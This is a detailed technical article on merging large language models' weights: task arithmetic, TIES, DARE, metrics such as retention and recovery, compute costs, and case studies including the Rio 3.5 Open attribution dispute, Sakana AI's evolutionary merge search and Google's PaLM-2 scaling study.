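# Merging large language models: what it costs, where it fails, and the alternatives to retraining

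## What model merging is and where its costs arise

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks into one network without further training. Most current work on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and the usual aim is a single model with the separate strengths of several. The calculation is simple, often only adding and averaging, and takes minutes. Predicting whether the merged model will keep the abilities of the originals is much harder, and much of the expense comes from testing it and restoring the abilities it has lost.

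A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that fix this computation are its weights, and even a small current model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the desired ones. Developers first train a model on a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller and narrower set of examples: worked mathematics problems, say, or records of calls to outside software. Two fine-tuning runs that start from the same model, one on mathematics and one on tool use, yield two models with the same structure and slightly different numbers. The common starting point is the base model, and each copy trained further for one domain is a specialist. (Papers often write "expert" for specialist,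 which invites confusion with mixture-of-experts models. There a small router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, and those also go by the name of experts.)

Running several specialist models has two drawbacks, according to *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023). Each model needs its own storage and deployment, and models trained separately cannot draw on what the others learned. Training one model on all the tasks together avoids both problems, but it requires a full training run and all the data at the same time, and the developer must work out how to mix the datasets. A merged model needs no more computing resources to run than one specialist, because it has the same number of weights.

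There are many models available to merge. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them in June 2026. Large developers also train specialist models deliberately. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek, Kimi and NVIDIA as developers that split training by domain. Each specialist starts from the same saved model and gets its own data and rewards, so that teams can work in parallel, and the developer then combines the results into one model. The recent releases that the paper names for this last step used distillation, a form of training, rather than merging. This hints that merging, which takes less computing power, may not be enough, though one would also expect companies with computing power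 to spare to choose distillation.

### Adding up the changes

Write θ₀ for the list of all the base model's weights and θ₁ for the same list in a specialist. The specialist's task vector is the difference, weight by weight:

τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

The term "task vector" comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). A task vector contains exactly the changes that fine-tuning made, so adding it to the base model reproduces the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it from the base model can reduce the behavior that fine-tuning taught. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little change in how well the model predicted ordinary text.

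The oldest merging formula is the plain average of n specialists:

merged weights = (θ₁ + … + θₙ) / n = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ) / n

*Model soups* (2022) applied weight averaging to a narrower problem. Researchers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep the best run. Averaging the weights of the runs often gave a better model than the best single run, and the averaged model took no more compute to use. Those runs had all learned the same task. When the models specialize in different tasks, dividing by the number of models hurts performance, because a change that only one of five models made shrinks to a fifth of its size.

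Task arithmetic replaces the division by an adjustable number λ, the scaling coefficient:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ (τ₁ + … + τₙ)

Setting λ to 1/n gives averaging again. In practice, people try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Some merges use a separate coefficient for each specialist. Ilharco and colleagues tried the formula on eight image-classification tasks with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2% at best.

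They also found that task vectors for different tasks are close to orthogonal, meaning that multiplying two of them weight by weight and adding the products gives a sum near zero relative to their size. Task vectors can still conflict when this sum is near zero, because agreements and disagreements can cancel. Yadav and colleagues compared individual weights and found many that specialists had moved in opposite directions. These conflicts appeared even with only two models and became more common as the number rose towards eleven.

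Loss from clashing changes is called interference. Yadav and colleagues distinguish two sources of it. Two specialists may push the same weight in opposite directions, or one specialist may depend on a change that the others hardly made, so that their small, unimportant values dilute it. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes these small values as noise that accumulates during fine-tuning. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to Model Merging for LLMs* uses an admittedly oversimplified comparison of the weights to a sports field. Training on summarization alters the ground between the 10- and 30-yard lines, training on French summarization alters yards 25 to 35, and the changes interfere where they overlap, between yards 25 and 30.

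TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", tackles both sources in three steps.

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest k percent of the changes by size and set the rest to zero.
2. Choose a sign: for each weight, add up the trimmed changes of all specialists and take the sign of the sum.
3. Average those that agree: for each weight, take the mean of the changes that have the chosen sign. Zeros and changes with the opposite sign do not count, not even in the divisor.

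The method multiplies the resulting merged task vector by λ and adds it to the base model. Specialists trimmed to the top 20% of their changes performed about as well as untrimmed ones.

### A merge by hand

The table uses an example with a four-weight base model and two specialists, A and B. Its lower three rows show the change each formula adds to the base model.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
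|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of A | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Task vector of B | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Averaging | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| TIES, no trimming, λ = 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The changes conflict directly at weight 1, which A's training raised by 0.4 and B's lowered by 0.2. Averaging and task arithmetic both set the weight between the two specialists' values. TIES adds 0.4 and −0.2, and because the sum is positive, it keeps all of A's change and discards B's, which leaves the weight 0.6 above B's value. With two specialists, TIES always keeps the larger of two conflicting changes, so it will tend to keep those of the specialist whose training moved the weights further, whether or not that specialist's ability matters more.

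Weights 3 and 4 show dilution. Only B changed weight 3, and averaging halves that change, while task arithmetic and TIES keep it in full. The specialists agree on weight 2, but task arithmetic adds their two changes and overshoots both. Lowering λ would fix this but would also shrink every other change. If TIES first trims each vector to the larger half of its changes, the −0.1 disappears from both and weight 2 returns to its base value, even though it was the only change A and B agreed on.

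The table doesn't show which row makes the best model. That has to be tested. On T5-large, an older language model, Yadav and colleagues report an average score of 88.8 for the separate specialists, 59.6 for plain averaging, 73.3 for task arithmetic and 76.9 for TIES. TIES was the best of the three merging methods but still scored about twelve points below the specialists. On the smaller T5-base, with standard settings and no data for adjusting them, task arithmetic scored 73.2 and TIES 69.7.

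### Dropping most of the changes

DARE, for "drop and rescale", thins out the task vectors before one of the other formulas adds them up. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change to zero at random with probability p and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p):

new change = 0 with probability p, otherwise τ / (1 − p)

The hope is that sparser vectors will conflict less often. With p = 0.5, A's vector (0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.2) might randomly become (0.8, 0, 0, 0.4) or (0, −0.2, 0, 0). This badly distorts a vector of four weights, but the method works surprisingly well in real models. Yu and colleagues removed 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes with little harm, and larger models tolerated more. Rescaling is essential, since removing even 30% or 40% of the changes without it did noticeable damage.

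The reason is that rescaling preserves the expected value of each change. A change τ survives with probability 1 − p and is then multiplied by 1/(1 − p), so on average it stays at τ. Most of a network's work consists of weighted sums, and their expected values stay the same as well. But the random draws also add noise. For one weight, the variance of the new change is τ² · p/(1 − p), which is 9τ² at p = 0.9 and 99τ² at p = 0.99. Over thousands of small terms the errors largely cancel, but the typical remaining error grows in proportion to τ. This is consistent with a limit that Yu and colleagues found. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes weights by less than 0.002, whereas continued pre-training, a longer course of training on general text, can change them by around 0.03. Changes that large make the remaining errors about fifteen times as large, and DARE failed in that range.

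Other formulas use sample data. Fisher merging uses it to set how much each weight should count, and RegMean uses it to solve for the merged weights that best reproduce the specialists' internal outputs.

### Why merging usually needs a shared base

All these formulas pair weights by position, so the models must have the same architecture. Merging also only makes sense if the paired weights have similar functions. This is generally not true of networks that started from different random weights, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

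Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. Consider a network with one input x and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then multiplies the two outputs by the outgoing weights and adds them. If the incoming weights are (1, −1) and the outgoing weights are (2, 5), the network outputs 6 for x = 3 and 15 for x = −3. A second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with incoming weights (−1, 1) and outgoing weights (5, 2), so it gives the same output for every input. Averaging the two networks gives incoming weights (0, 0) and outgoing weights (3.5, 3.5), and the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

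Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, calculate that a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each has (n!)^L equivalent ways to order its neurons, or about 3.6 million for a single layer of ten. Two separate training runs have no reason to arrive at the same order, whereas fine-tuned copies inherit theirs from the base model. The need for a shared base is strong but not absolute, because researchers have developed methods that look for a matching order before averaging separately trained networks.

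The loss gives another reason. Averaging two models gives the midpoint of the straight line between their weights. If the loss along that line never rises noticeably above that of the worse model, the two models have linear mode connectivity, and the midpoint is a usable model. If the loss does rise, its highest point above the worse model's loss is the loss barrier. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way from the base model, so models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay in one low-loss region, while separately trained networks may be in different ones.

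Song and Zheng give a bound that makes the role of distance precise. The loss at the midpoint exceeds the average of the two ends by at most

(K / 8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K measures how sharply the landscape can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models. Twice the distance allows four times the damage.

This is an upper limit, not a prediction, and it applies to only one loss. A mathematics specialist and a tool-use specialist are trained on different losses, and weights that give a low value on one may give a high value on the other. Song and Zheng list as an open question why the common valley is wide enough for such different tasks in models with billions of weights. A shared base therefore makes a merge possible but does not guarantee a good one, since A and B in the example above also shared a base.

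### Distillation

Merging is one form of model fusion, which Cai and colleagues define in their survey as building one model from several by combining weights, by matching the signals inside the networks, or by distillation, provided the finished model runs without the originals. This definition excludes ensembles, which run several models on the same question and pool the answers.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of one or more teacher models. In its simplest form the teacher writes text and the student learns to give high probability to each token the teacher wrote. A richer form compares the probabilities the two models assign to every possible next token, which requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

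D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) · log [ P(token) / Q(token) ]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average logarithm of how many times more likely each token is under P than under Q. Each token is weighted by its probability under P. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and large if Q gives little probability to tokens that P often produces.

The divergence depends on whether the teacher or the student comes first. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 with the teacher first and about 0.51 with the student first. The teacher-first version grows when the student gives low probability to tokens that the teacher gives high probability, and the student-first version grows when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. Xie and colleagues use the teacher-first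 version for off-policy distillation, where the student trains on text the teacher wrote, and the student-first version for on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text the student wrote.

### Retention and recovery

There are two common ways to report how much of a specialist model's ability a merged model keeps, and they can give opposite impressions of the same result.

retention = combined model's score / specialist's score

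recovery = (combined model's score − base model's score) / (specialist's score − base model's score)

Suppose the base model scores 60 on a test, the specialist 70 and the merged model 61. Recovery is 1/10, or 10%, because the merged model keeps only one of the ten points that fine-tuning added. Retention is 61/70, or 87%, which makes the merge look successful, although the base model alone would have a retention of 86%.

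The 98.9% and 91.2% reported by Ilharco and colleagues are retention figures and should be read with the same caution. The largest CLIP model in their study averaged 64.8% on the eight tasks before fine-tuning and 94.0% after it, so the original model, with no fine-tuning or merging, would already have a retention of about 69%.

*FusionEval* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from the group that wrote the survey, reports a starker case. The group trained five specialists from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and merged them by task arithmetic. On a test of tool use, the tool-use specialist scored 66.0 and the merged model 31.1, a retention of 47%. The other four specialists, which had no training in tool use, scored 29.7 or 29.8. If their scores approximate the base model's, the merged model recovered about 4% of the tool-use specialist's gain. Recovery describes this merge better than retention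 does, because the merged model scored barely higher than specialists with no training in tool use.

Recovery also has a weakness: when the specialist gained little over its base model, dividing by that gain exaggerates small differences. Xie and colleagues had an instruction-following specialist that beat its base model, Qwen3-8B, by just 4.3 points in validation. One merge reached a recovery of 156.5% there, although it scored less than two and a half points above the specialist. For their main results, they add up the gains over several tests before dividing, which dampens such swings. They also use the word "retention" differently, to mean the average change in points on tests outside the specialists' domains.

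Both measures depend on an accurate score for the specialist. In one check, Xie and colleagues found that every question in a test set was also in the specialist's training data, which inflated the specialist's score by more than 40 points and would make any merge look bad by comparison.

### Five costs

Merging models has five costs, one of which is the calculation itself. Yu and colleagues use the phrase "free lunch" in the subtitle of the DARE paper, which is a fair description of the calculation but not of merging as a whole.

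Specialist models have to be trained before they can be merged. For each of the five specialists in FusionEval, Cai and colleagues prepared between roughly 180,000 and 334,000 examples and planned five passes through them. A developer who downloads finished specialists avoids this work, but one who trains specialists in order to merge them has to count it. Merge timings don't include it.

Computing the merge is the quick part. Task arithmetic on the five Qwen3-4B specialists took 0.62 minutes on a data-center graphics processor, excluding the time to load and save the weights. Xie and colleagues also describe merging as taking minutes, on ordinary processors.

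Choosing the settings means repeating the merge and checking each version. Cai and colleagues allowed 10 candidates for task arithmetic and 30 each for TIES and DARE; Xie and colleagues went up to 64 for one small model and one set of specialists. The search is hard to skip because changing one coefficient can ruin a result. In a merge of three Qwen3-8B specialists, raising the mathematics specialist's coefficient from 1.3 to 1.6, with the other two at 0.7, took recovery in mathematics from 83% to minus 118%. For FusionEval, Cai and colleagues estimate search time by multiplying the time for one merge by the number of candidates, which gives about six minutes for task arithmetic. This leaves out the time each candidate took to answer 151 questions, some with a limit of 32,768 tokens, which was almost certainly longer than the merging time.

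The selected model needs a separate evaluation, because the highest score among thirty candidates is partly due to luck on the questions used to select it. Xie and colleagues use different questions for selection and testing. Cai and colleagues drew both sets from the same collections and state that their full evaluation is therefore not an independent test, though it is large, with about 9,000 scored answers per model.

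Repairing what a merge loses can take several orders of magnitude more compute than the merge itself. This compute is usually measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). Light repairs exist, but the two that Cai and colleagues applied to their merged Qwen3-4B model raised its worst retention by about 0.01 at most and lowered the average. Distillation recovers far more. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports 97.0% recovery after 550 GPU-hours of distilling several specialists into one model and another 35 of refinement. Doubling the length of the main stage instead of adding refinement brought recovery only to 94.0%.

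Published GPU-hour figures also differ in what they include. Those from Xie and colleagues cover the training run but omit generating the teacher models' text beforehand, validation, and the other runs in the search for good settings. An omitted item can be as large as the reported total. For their Qwen3-8B specialists, generating the text took 14 to 45 GPU-hours, while the form of distillation on it that used the least compute took 18 to 26.

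## Computing a merge and choosing its settings: Rio 3.5 Open and Sakana AI

In June 2026 IplanRIO, the IT company of Rio de Janeiro's city government, released Rio 3.5 Open, a model with 397 billion weights. IplanRIO originally described it, in *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, as "post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", meaning that the company had taken an open model from Alibaba and trained it further. On June 14 Nex-AGI, a laboratory in Shanghai, objected on GitHub, where a user named 00INDEX called the weights a direct mixture of Qwen and the laboratory's own open model, Nex N2 Pro, with no sign of any training in Rio.

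Nex-AGI removed the built-in instruction that identified the model as Rio, then asked it 120 questions about its identity. According to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), 95 of the answers contained "Nex" and none contained "Rio". Nex-AGI also wrote on X that the model identified itself as Nex N2 Pro. These answers are weak evidence by themselves, because a model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's name.

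The comparison of weights is much stronger. If Rio 3.5 is a blend of the two models, all its weights should satisfy

Rio − Qwen = α (Nex − Qwen)

with roughly the same α everywhere. Nex-AGI fitted α separately for different parts of the network and got values from 0.571 to 0.586, which it rounded to 0.6. The cosine similarity of the two sides was between 0.984 and 0.993, where 1 means that two sets of changes point in exactly the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated. Separate training in Rio would have moved the weights in a direction of its own. A cosine of 0.984 does leave a remainder about 18% as long as the whole difference. Rounding might explain it, since the usual two-byte format keeps only two or three significant digits and fine-tuning changes weights very little, but a small amount of extra training could also hide there.

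Nex-AGI had a stake in the result, and AkitaOnRails did not repeat the analysis. Still, IplanRIO acknowledged in its corrected model description, prefeitura-rio's *rio 3.5 open 397b*, that it had merged Nex N2 Pro and Qwen 3.5 and then used on-policy distillation from a stronger model. It said it had uploaded the merged version by mistake instead of the distilled one, apologized, and promised the correct file. The licenses of both source models allow merging, so the dispute was about credit. *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that IplanRIO blamed the missing credit on human error and said it had chosen merging because it was efficient and required little computing power.

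What such a merge could achieve is a separate matter. Nex-AGI had itself trained N2 Pro from a Qwen 3.5 model. If that was the same Qwen model that IplanRIO used, the mixture can be rewritten as

0.6 · Nex + 0.4 · Qwen = Qwen + 0.6 · (Nex − Qwen)

which is task arithmetic with a single task vector and λ = 0.6. There is no second specialist in it, so the merge had no new skill to add to those of Nex N2 Pro. It shrank all of Nex-AGI's changes to 60% of their size. This could still help where Nex-AGI's training had damaged something in Qwen, but only a comparison with Nex N2 Pro would show it, and IplanRIO's original table reported gains over Qwen. Even there the record was mixed: Rio 3.5 scored 81.6 against Qwen's 84.7 on a test of video understanding. On AkitaOnRails' own programming task, Nex N2 Pro got 83 points out of 100 and Qwen 42, so a merge that landed anywhere between them would beat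 Qwen and lose to Nex.

### Moving 2.4 terabytes

A rough calculation supports IplanRIO's claim of low cost. At two bytes per weight, a model with 397 billion weights takes up 794 GB. The computer has to read two such models and write a third, about 2.4 TB in all. This takes roughly 20 minutes at 2 GB per second, a reasonable speed for a solid-state drive.

Each merged weight needs two multiplications and one addition, or about 1.2 trillion operations for the whole model. A modern graphics processor can do that in a fraction of a second, so nearly all of the 20 minutes is spent moving data. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight the token uses: two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections. Qwen 3.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its weights for each token, so training takes about 100 billion operations per token.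 The merge therefore takes about as many operations as training on twelve tokens, the length of a short sentence, while fine-tuning runs use at least millions of tokens.

Few computers can hold 2.4 TB in memory at once, but MergeKit, the open-source toolkit that made language-model merging popular, does not need to load the full models together. The user writes a short recipe that lists the source models and a formula. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the program then matches tensors (blocks of weights, such as a single matrix in a layer) by name and applies the formula to them. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) lists lazy loading among the toolkit's core components, which means the program reads a tensor from disk only when it needs it. It can load a matrix from the first model and the matching one from the second, combine them, write the result and free the memory before moving on to the next pair.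 A matrix of 100 million weights takes up 200 MB, so the two originals and the result need 600 MB, however large the full models are.

A desktop computer with enough disk space can compute a weighted average this way, though each additional source model adds another copy of the tensor to memory. Some formulas are harder to fit into this procedure. In TIES trimming, ranking the changes across a whole task vector requires an extra pass over the files, and the alternative is to rank them separately within each tensor.

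Running the merged model takes more memory than merging it one tensor at a time. AkitaOnRails had a machine with 128 GB of memory, which was plenty for such a merge but too little to run Rio 3.5, so the model went untested. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B NVFP4*, the description of a compressed copy, gives speeds on four workstation graphics cards. With 32 requests at once and short prompts, the cards generated 1,159 tokens per second in total. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions with answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about half an hour, already longer than the merge. With answers of 10,000 tokens, which are common for models that reason at length, it would take nearly two and a half hours. A developer can't work out from the formula whether to use 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8, and each value tried would need its own test.

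### Evolving a recipe

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used a search algorithm to choose the settings. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues set out to build a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started from three specialist models with seven billion weights each, all descended from the base model Mistral-7B. Shisa Gamma was good at Japanese, while WizardMath and Abel were good at mathematics in English.

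The main search by Akiba and colleagues looked for mixing weights. It used DARE together with TIES and adjusted six numbers, two for each specialist, which set how strongly its changes count and what share of them to keep. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a batch of random candidates from a region around its current best guess, scores them, and then shifts and reshapes the region towards those that did well. For six numbers the batch size was nine, so the limit of 1,000 candidates allowed about 111 rounds. The team also tried giving different groups of layers their own settings, but this brought no notable improvement with the limited data they had.

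Sakana AI scored each candidate by building the merged model and having it answer 1,069 grade-school math word problems translated into Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was correct and the reasoning was in Japanese. They then tested the highest-scoring candidate on 250 other problems from the same collection. The table gives the percentage correct on those 250 problems and the average score on nine tests of general Japanese ability.

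| Model | Japanese mathematics | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base model) | 2.0 | 55.7 |
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, settings from a tutorial | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, settings from a tutorial | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| DARE with TIES, searched settings | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Searched order of layers | 36.4 | 53.2 |
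| Both searches combined | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The merged model beat the best specialist by 22 points, in contrast to the losses in the previous section. The scoring rule explains much of this gain. Correct solutions written in English received no credit, so the mathematics specialists scored far below their real ability, while Shisa Gamma could write Japanese but could not solve the problems. This is probably the most favorable situation for merging, because the source models have complementary skills and the test gives credit only for using them together.

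Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each of the three source models, which is a fairer comparison with the merge. The best fine-tuned model scored 43.2%, about nine points below the merge, and averaged only 55.9 in general Japanese.

Both merges use the same formula and the same three models, so the search itself accounts for the gain from 35.2% to 52.0%. Two features of the winning recipe would have been hard to guess. The three mixing weights added up to nearly 2, which amplified the specialists' changes rather than averaging them. The recipe also kept a much larger share of Shisa Gamma's changes than of the other two models'. Shisa Gamma descends from a model with continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. Yu and colleagues had found that DARE breaks down on changes of that kind, and dropping fewer of them apparently avoided the problem.

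The merged model averaged 70.5 on nine tests of general Japanese, compared with Shisa Gamma's 66.1, but about half of that gain came from mathematics. One of the nine is another test of Japanese mathematics, in a different format, on which the score rose from 29.6 to 50.0. Reading comprehension also improved, but the score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.1 to 65.7.

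### Searching over the order of layers

The second search kept the weights in every layer fixed and changed the path signals take through the layers. Each of these models has a stack of 32 layers, and a merged model can take some layers from one model and some from another. Hobbyists had already been stacking layers this way, which they called "frankenmerging", mostly using one standard recipe that scored 0% in Sakana's test.

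With 64 layers to choose from, plus the option of skipping a step, there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths of 60 steps, a number with 109 digits. Akiba and colleagues reduced this by listing all 64 layers in order three times and searching only over whether to include or skip each of the 192 entries. This still leaves 2¹⁹² possibilities, a number with 58 digits. The search also set a scaling factor for each jump between layers, because a layer may receive values far outside its usual range when its input comes from a different layer than in its original model. Removing the factors from a finished model lowered its performance by more than 20 percent.

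The layer search worked less well than mixing weights. The best path through the layers of Abel and Shisa Gamma scored 36.4% in mathematics and lost much of the Japanese ability. Applying the layer search to the already merged model, with Shisa Gamma as partner, raised the mathematics score from 52.0% to 55.2%. That is eight more correct answers out of 250, close to what chance could produce. The model also grew from seven to ten billion weights, and its average score in general Japanese fell by more than four points. The search tried 12,800 candidates, 128 in each of 100 rounds. Its main advantage is that the models need not share a base, since no formula has to pair up their weights.

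### Where the month goes

The search for mixing weights tested 1,000 candidates on 1,069 questions each, producing over a million written solutions. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimated in *MERGE³* that generating these answers took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations and that the full search would run for well over a month on one NVIDIA 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. That is about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per candidate. Merging seven billion weights takes perhaps ten operations per weight, or 7 × 10¹⁰ in total, so testing a candidate takes more than 50,000 times as many operations as making it.

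The gap in time is smaller because disk speed limits merging, but it is still large. Dividing a month among 1,000 candidates gives 43 minutes each. Reading the base model and three specialists and writing the result moves about 70 GB, which takes 35 seconds at the speed assumed above.

The search need not take a month. That figure implies that the card performs about 1.5 trillion operations per second, when it can in theory do more than 100 trillion. A processor generating one answer at a time spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so answering many questions at once would shorten the search considerably. This would not reduce the number of operations, which grows with the size of the model and the length of the answers. For a model like Rio 3.5, on the four cards mentioned earlier, testing 1,000 candidates with 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about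 20 days, plus two weeks for reading and writing files.

### Scoring candidates on twenty questions

MERGE³ reduces computation by testing each candidate merge on far fewer questions and estimating its results on the rest. For the Japanese mathematics problems, Mencattini and colleagues used 2% of the data, or about 21 questions. They found that choosing the questions at random worked as well as more elaborate selection methods.

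The estimate relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams such as the SAT. It models the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · γ + β))

where γ describes the abilities of the model, α the abilities the question calls for, and β the difficulty of the question. Mencattini and colleagues fitted α and β to published results of other models on the same kind of question. Each specialist then answers the full set once, which gives its γ.

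The shortcut is to assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of the specialists' abilities. For a question with α = 1 and β = 1, the formula gives a specialist with ability 2 a 73% chance of answering correctly and a specialist with ability 0 a 27% chance. An equal mix of the two has ability 1 and a 50% chance. For each candidate, the program uses the 21 actual answers to find the best-fitting weights, then predicts the other 1,048 answers without generating them. The estimated accuracy combines the observed answers and the predictions in proportion to their number. In a second version, the observed answers count for more.

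Mencattini and colleagues report a total of 7.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, about a fiftieth of the original. The number of answers needed falls by a similar factor, from 1,069,000 to about 24,000, which covers 21 questions for each of a thousand candidates and one full pass for each of three specialists. At the same speed, the search would take between half a day and a day instead of a month. They describe the resulting model's accuracy on the Japanese problems as competitive with that of a model found by searching on the full data. Their estimators had smaller errors than standard ones on all five benchmarks they tried.

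The assumption about abilities is the weak point. If the specialists interfere with each other, the merged model can be worse than any sensible mixture of them. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that only merges that improve on the originals matter for the search. Their reply is somewhat circular, because the search has to identify bad candidates before discarding them. But the fitted weights don't have to equal the mixing weights of the merge, so a candidate that fails most of its 21 questions can still get a low estimate.

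### Overfitting to the search questions

Any search of this kind can select a candidate that scored well by luck. Suppose that 1,000 candidates all have a true accuracy of 50% and that their errors are independent. The luckiest would score about 55% on a test of 1,069 questions, but on a test of 20 it would get around 17 right, or 85%. Real candidates resemble one another and answer the same questions, so the effect is smaller, and the predictions in MERGE³ reduce it further. But a search also tends to find the candidates whose scores the estimator exaggerates, so the winner's estimated score may be much too high even if the estimator's average error is small.

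Sakana guards against this in the reported score by using a separate set of 250 questions. Akiba and colleagues first ran the search on the collection's training questions, but the mathematics specialists had already learned from these, so the scores were misleading. They switched to questions from the collection's test set that did not overlap with the final 250. Both sets still contain the same type of short word problem, so the 52% score shows that the recipe works on new problems of this type but is little evidence of how well it works on other mathematics.

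Public leaderboards can create the same problem on a larger scale. Mencattini and colleagues estimated that around 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in early 2025 were merges. According to Akiba and colleagues, most merged models were built for the narrow set of tasks scored on this leaderboard. Without separate held-back questions, it is impossible to tell how much of a merge's high rank came from the choice of settings.

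### Fewer candidates

The other way to save compute is to test fewer recipes. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict how well untried settings will score and how uncertain those predictions are, and then tests the setting that looks most promising or most informative. In their survey, Song and Zheng report that this produces merges of competitive quality with considerably fewer evaluations than evolutionary search, especially when the settings are continuous numbers such as mixing weights. They consider evolutionary algorithms useful for finding new arrangements of layers, where each choice is whether to include a layer.

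Evolutionary search became easier to run in 2025, when Mencattini and colleagues released their software as a library called Mergenetic. The library can also search for several goals at once, such as accuracy in Italian and in German. It returns a set of merges in which any model that beats another on one goal is worse on at least one other, so the user still has to choose among them. *Model Merging* (2026) still treats scoring candidates as the bottleneck.

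Recent comparisons of merging methods, such as those by Cai and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, used much smaller searches than Sakana's, so a method may lose only because nobody found its best settings. Sakana gained 17 points from settings alone, more than the gap of about 14 points that Yadav and colleagues measured between plain averaging and task arithmetic on T5-large.

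## Merging more and larger models: Google's study and its successors

Sakana's search combined three models of seven billion weights each, and most earlier experiments also merged two or three models of that size or smaller. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* varied both the size and the number of models. Prateek Yadav, the lead researcher behind TIES, did this study as an intern at Google. His team took versions of Google's language model PaLM-2 with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights and fine-tuned each one separately on eight kinds of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis. The team then repeated this with copies of PaLM-2 that it had first trained to follow instructions, using data that excluded these eight kinds of task.

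The team merged two, four, six or eight of these 64 specialists at a time, using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES. Three random draws of specialists for each setting gave 384 merges. The table shows task arithmetic's average retention on seen tasks, meaning the tasks of the specialists in the merge. The last column is for a single instruction-tuned model that the team trained on all eight kinds of task.

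| Weights | Plain base, 2 merged | Plain base, 8 merged | Instruction-tuned base, 2 merged | Instruction-tuned base, 8 merged | Joint training, 8 kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 8 billion | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 24 billion | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 64 billion | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Larger models merged better, but whether the base model was instruction-tuned mattered more. After merging, eight specialists built from the smallest instruction-tuned model kept 86% of their scores, while eight built from the largest model without instruction tuning kept 67%. (The paper's text attributes the one-billion-weight model's figures to the eight-billion-weight model.) The team suggests that instruction tuning makes different tasks depend on different weights, so the specialists' changes interfere less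 with each other.

Part of the gap may arise only because retention is a weak measure, since a model trained to follow instructions can already attempt most of these tasks. Recovery can't be calculated from the study's result tables because they omit the base models' scores on seen tasks. The apparent effect of size may also partly reflect the weakness of retention, since larger base models are more capable.

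At 64 billion weights, all four methods reached 0.93 with eight instruction-tuned specialists. The team concludes that plain averaging can be enough for large, strong models, perhaps because they have so much spare capacity that conflicts matter less. This doesn't carry over to plain PaLM-2, where TIES scored 0.56 and task arithmetic 0.67 at 64 billion weights. At 24 billion, TIES scored 0.27 and task arithmetic 0.46. Much of the later work is on smaller models, such as the comparison by Xie and colleagues at 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

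### Tasks that no specialist trained on

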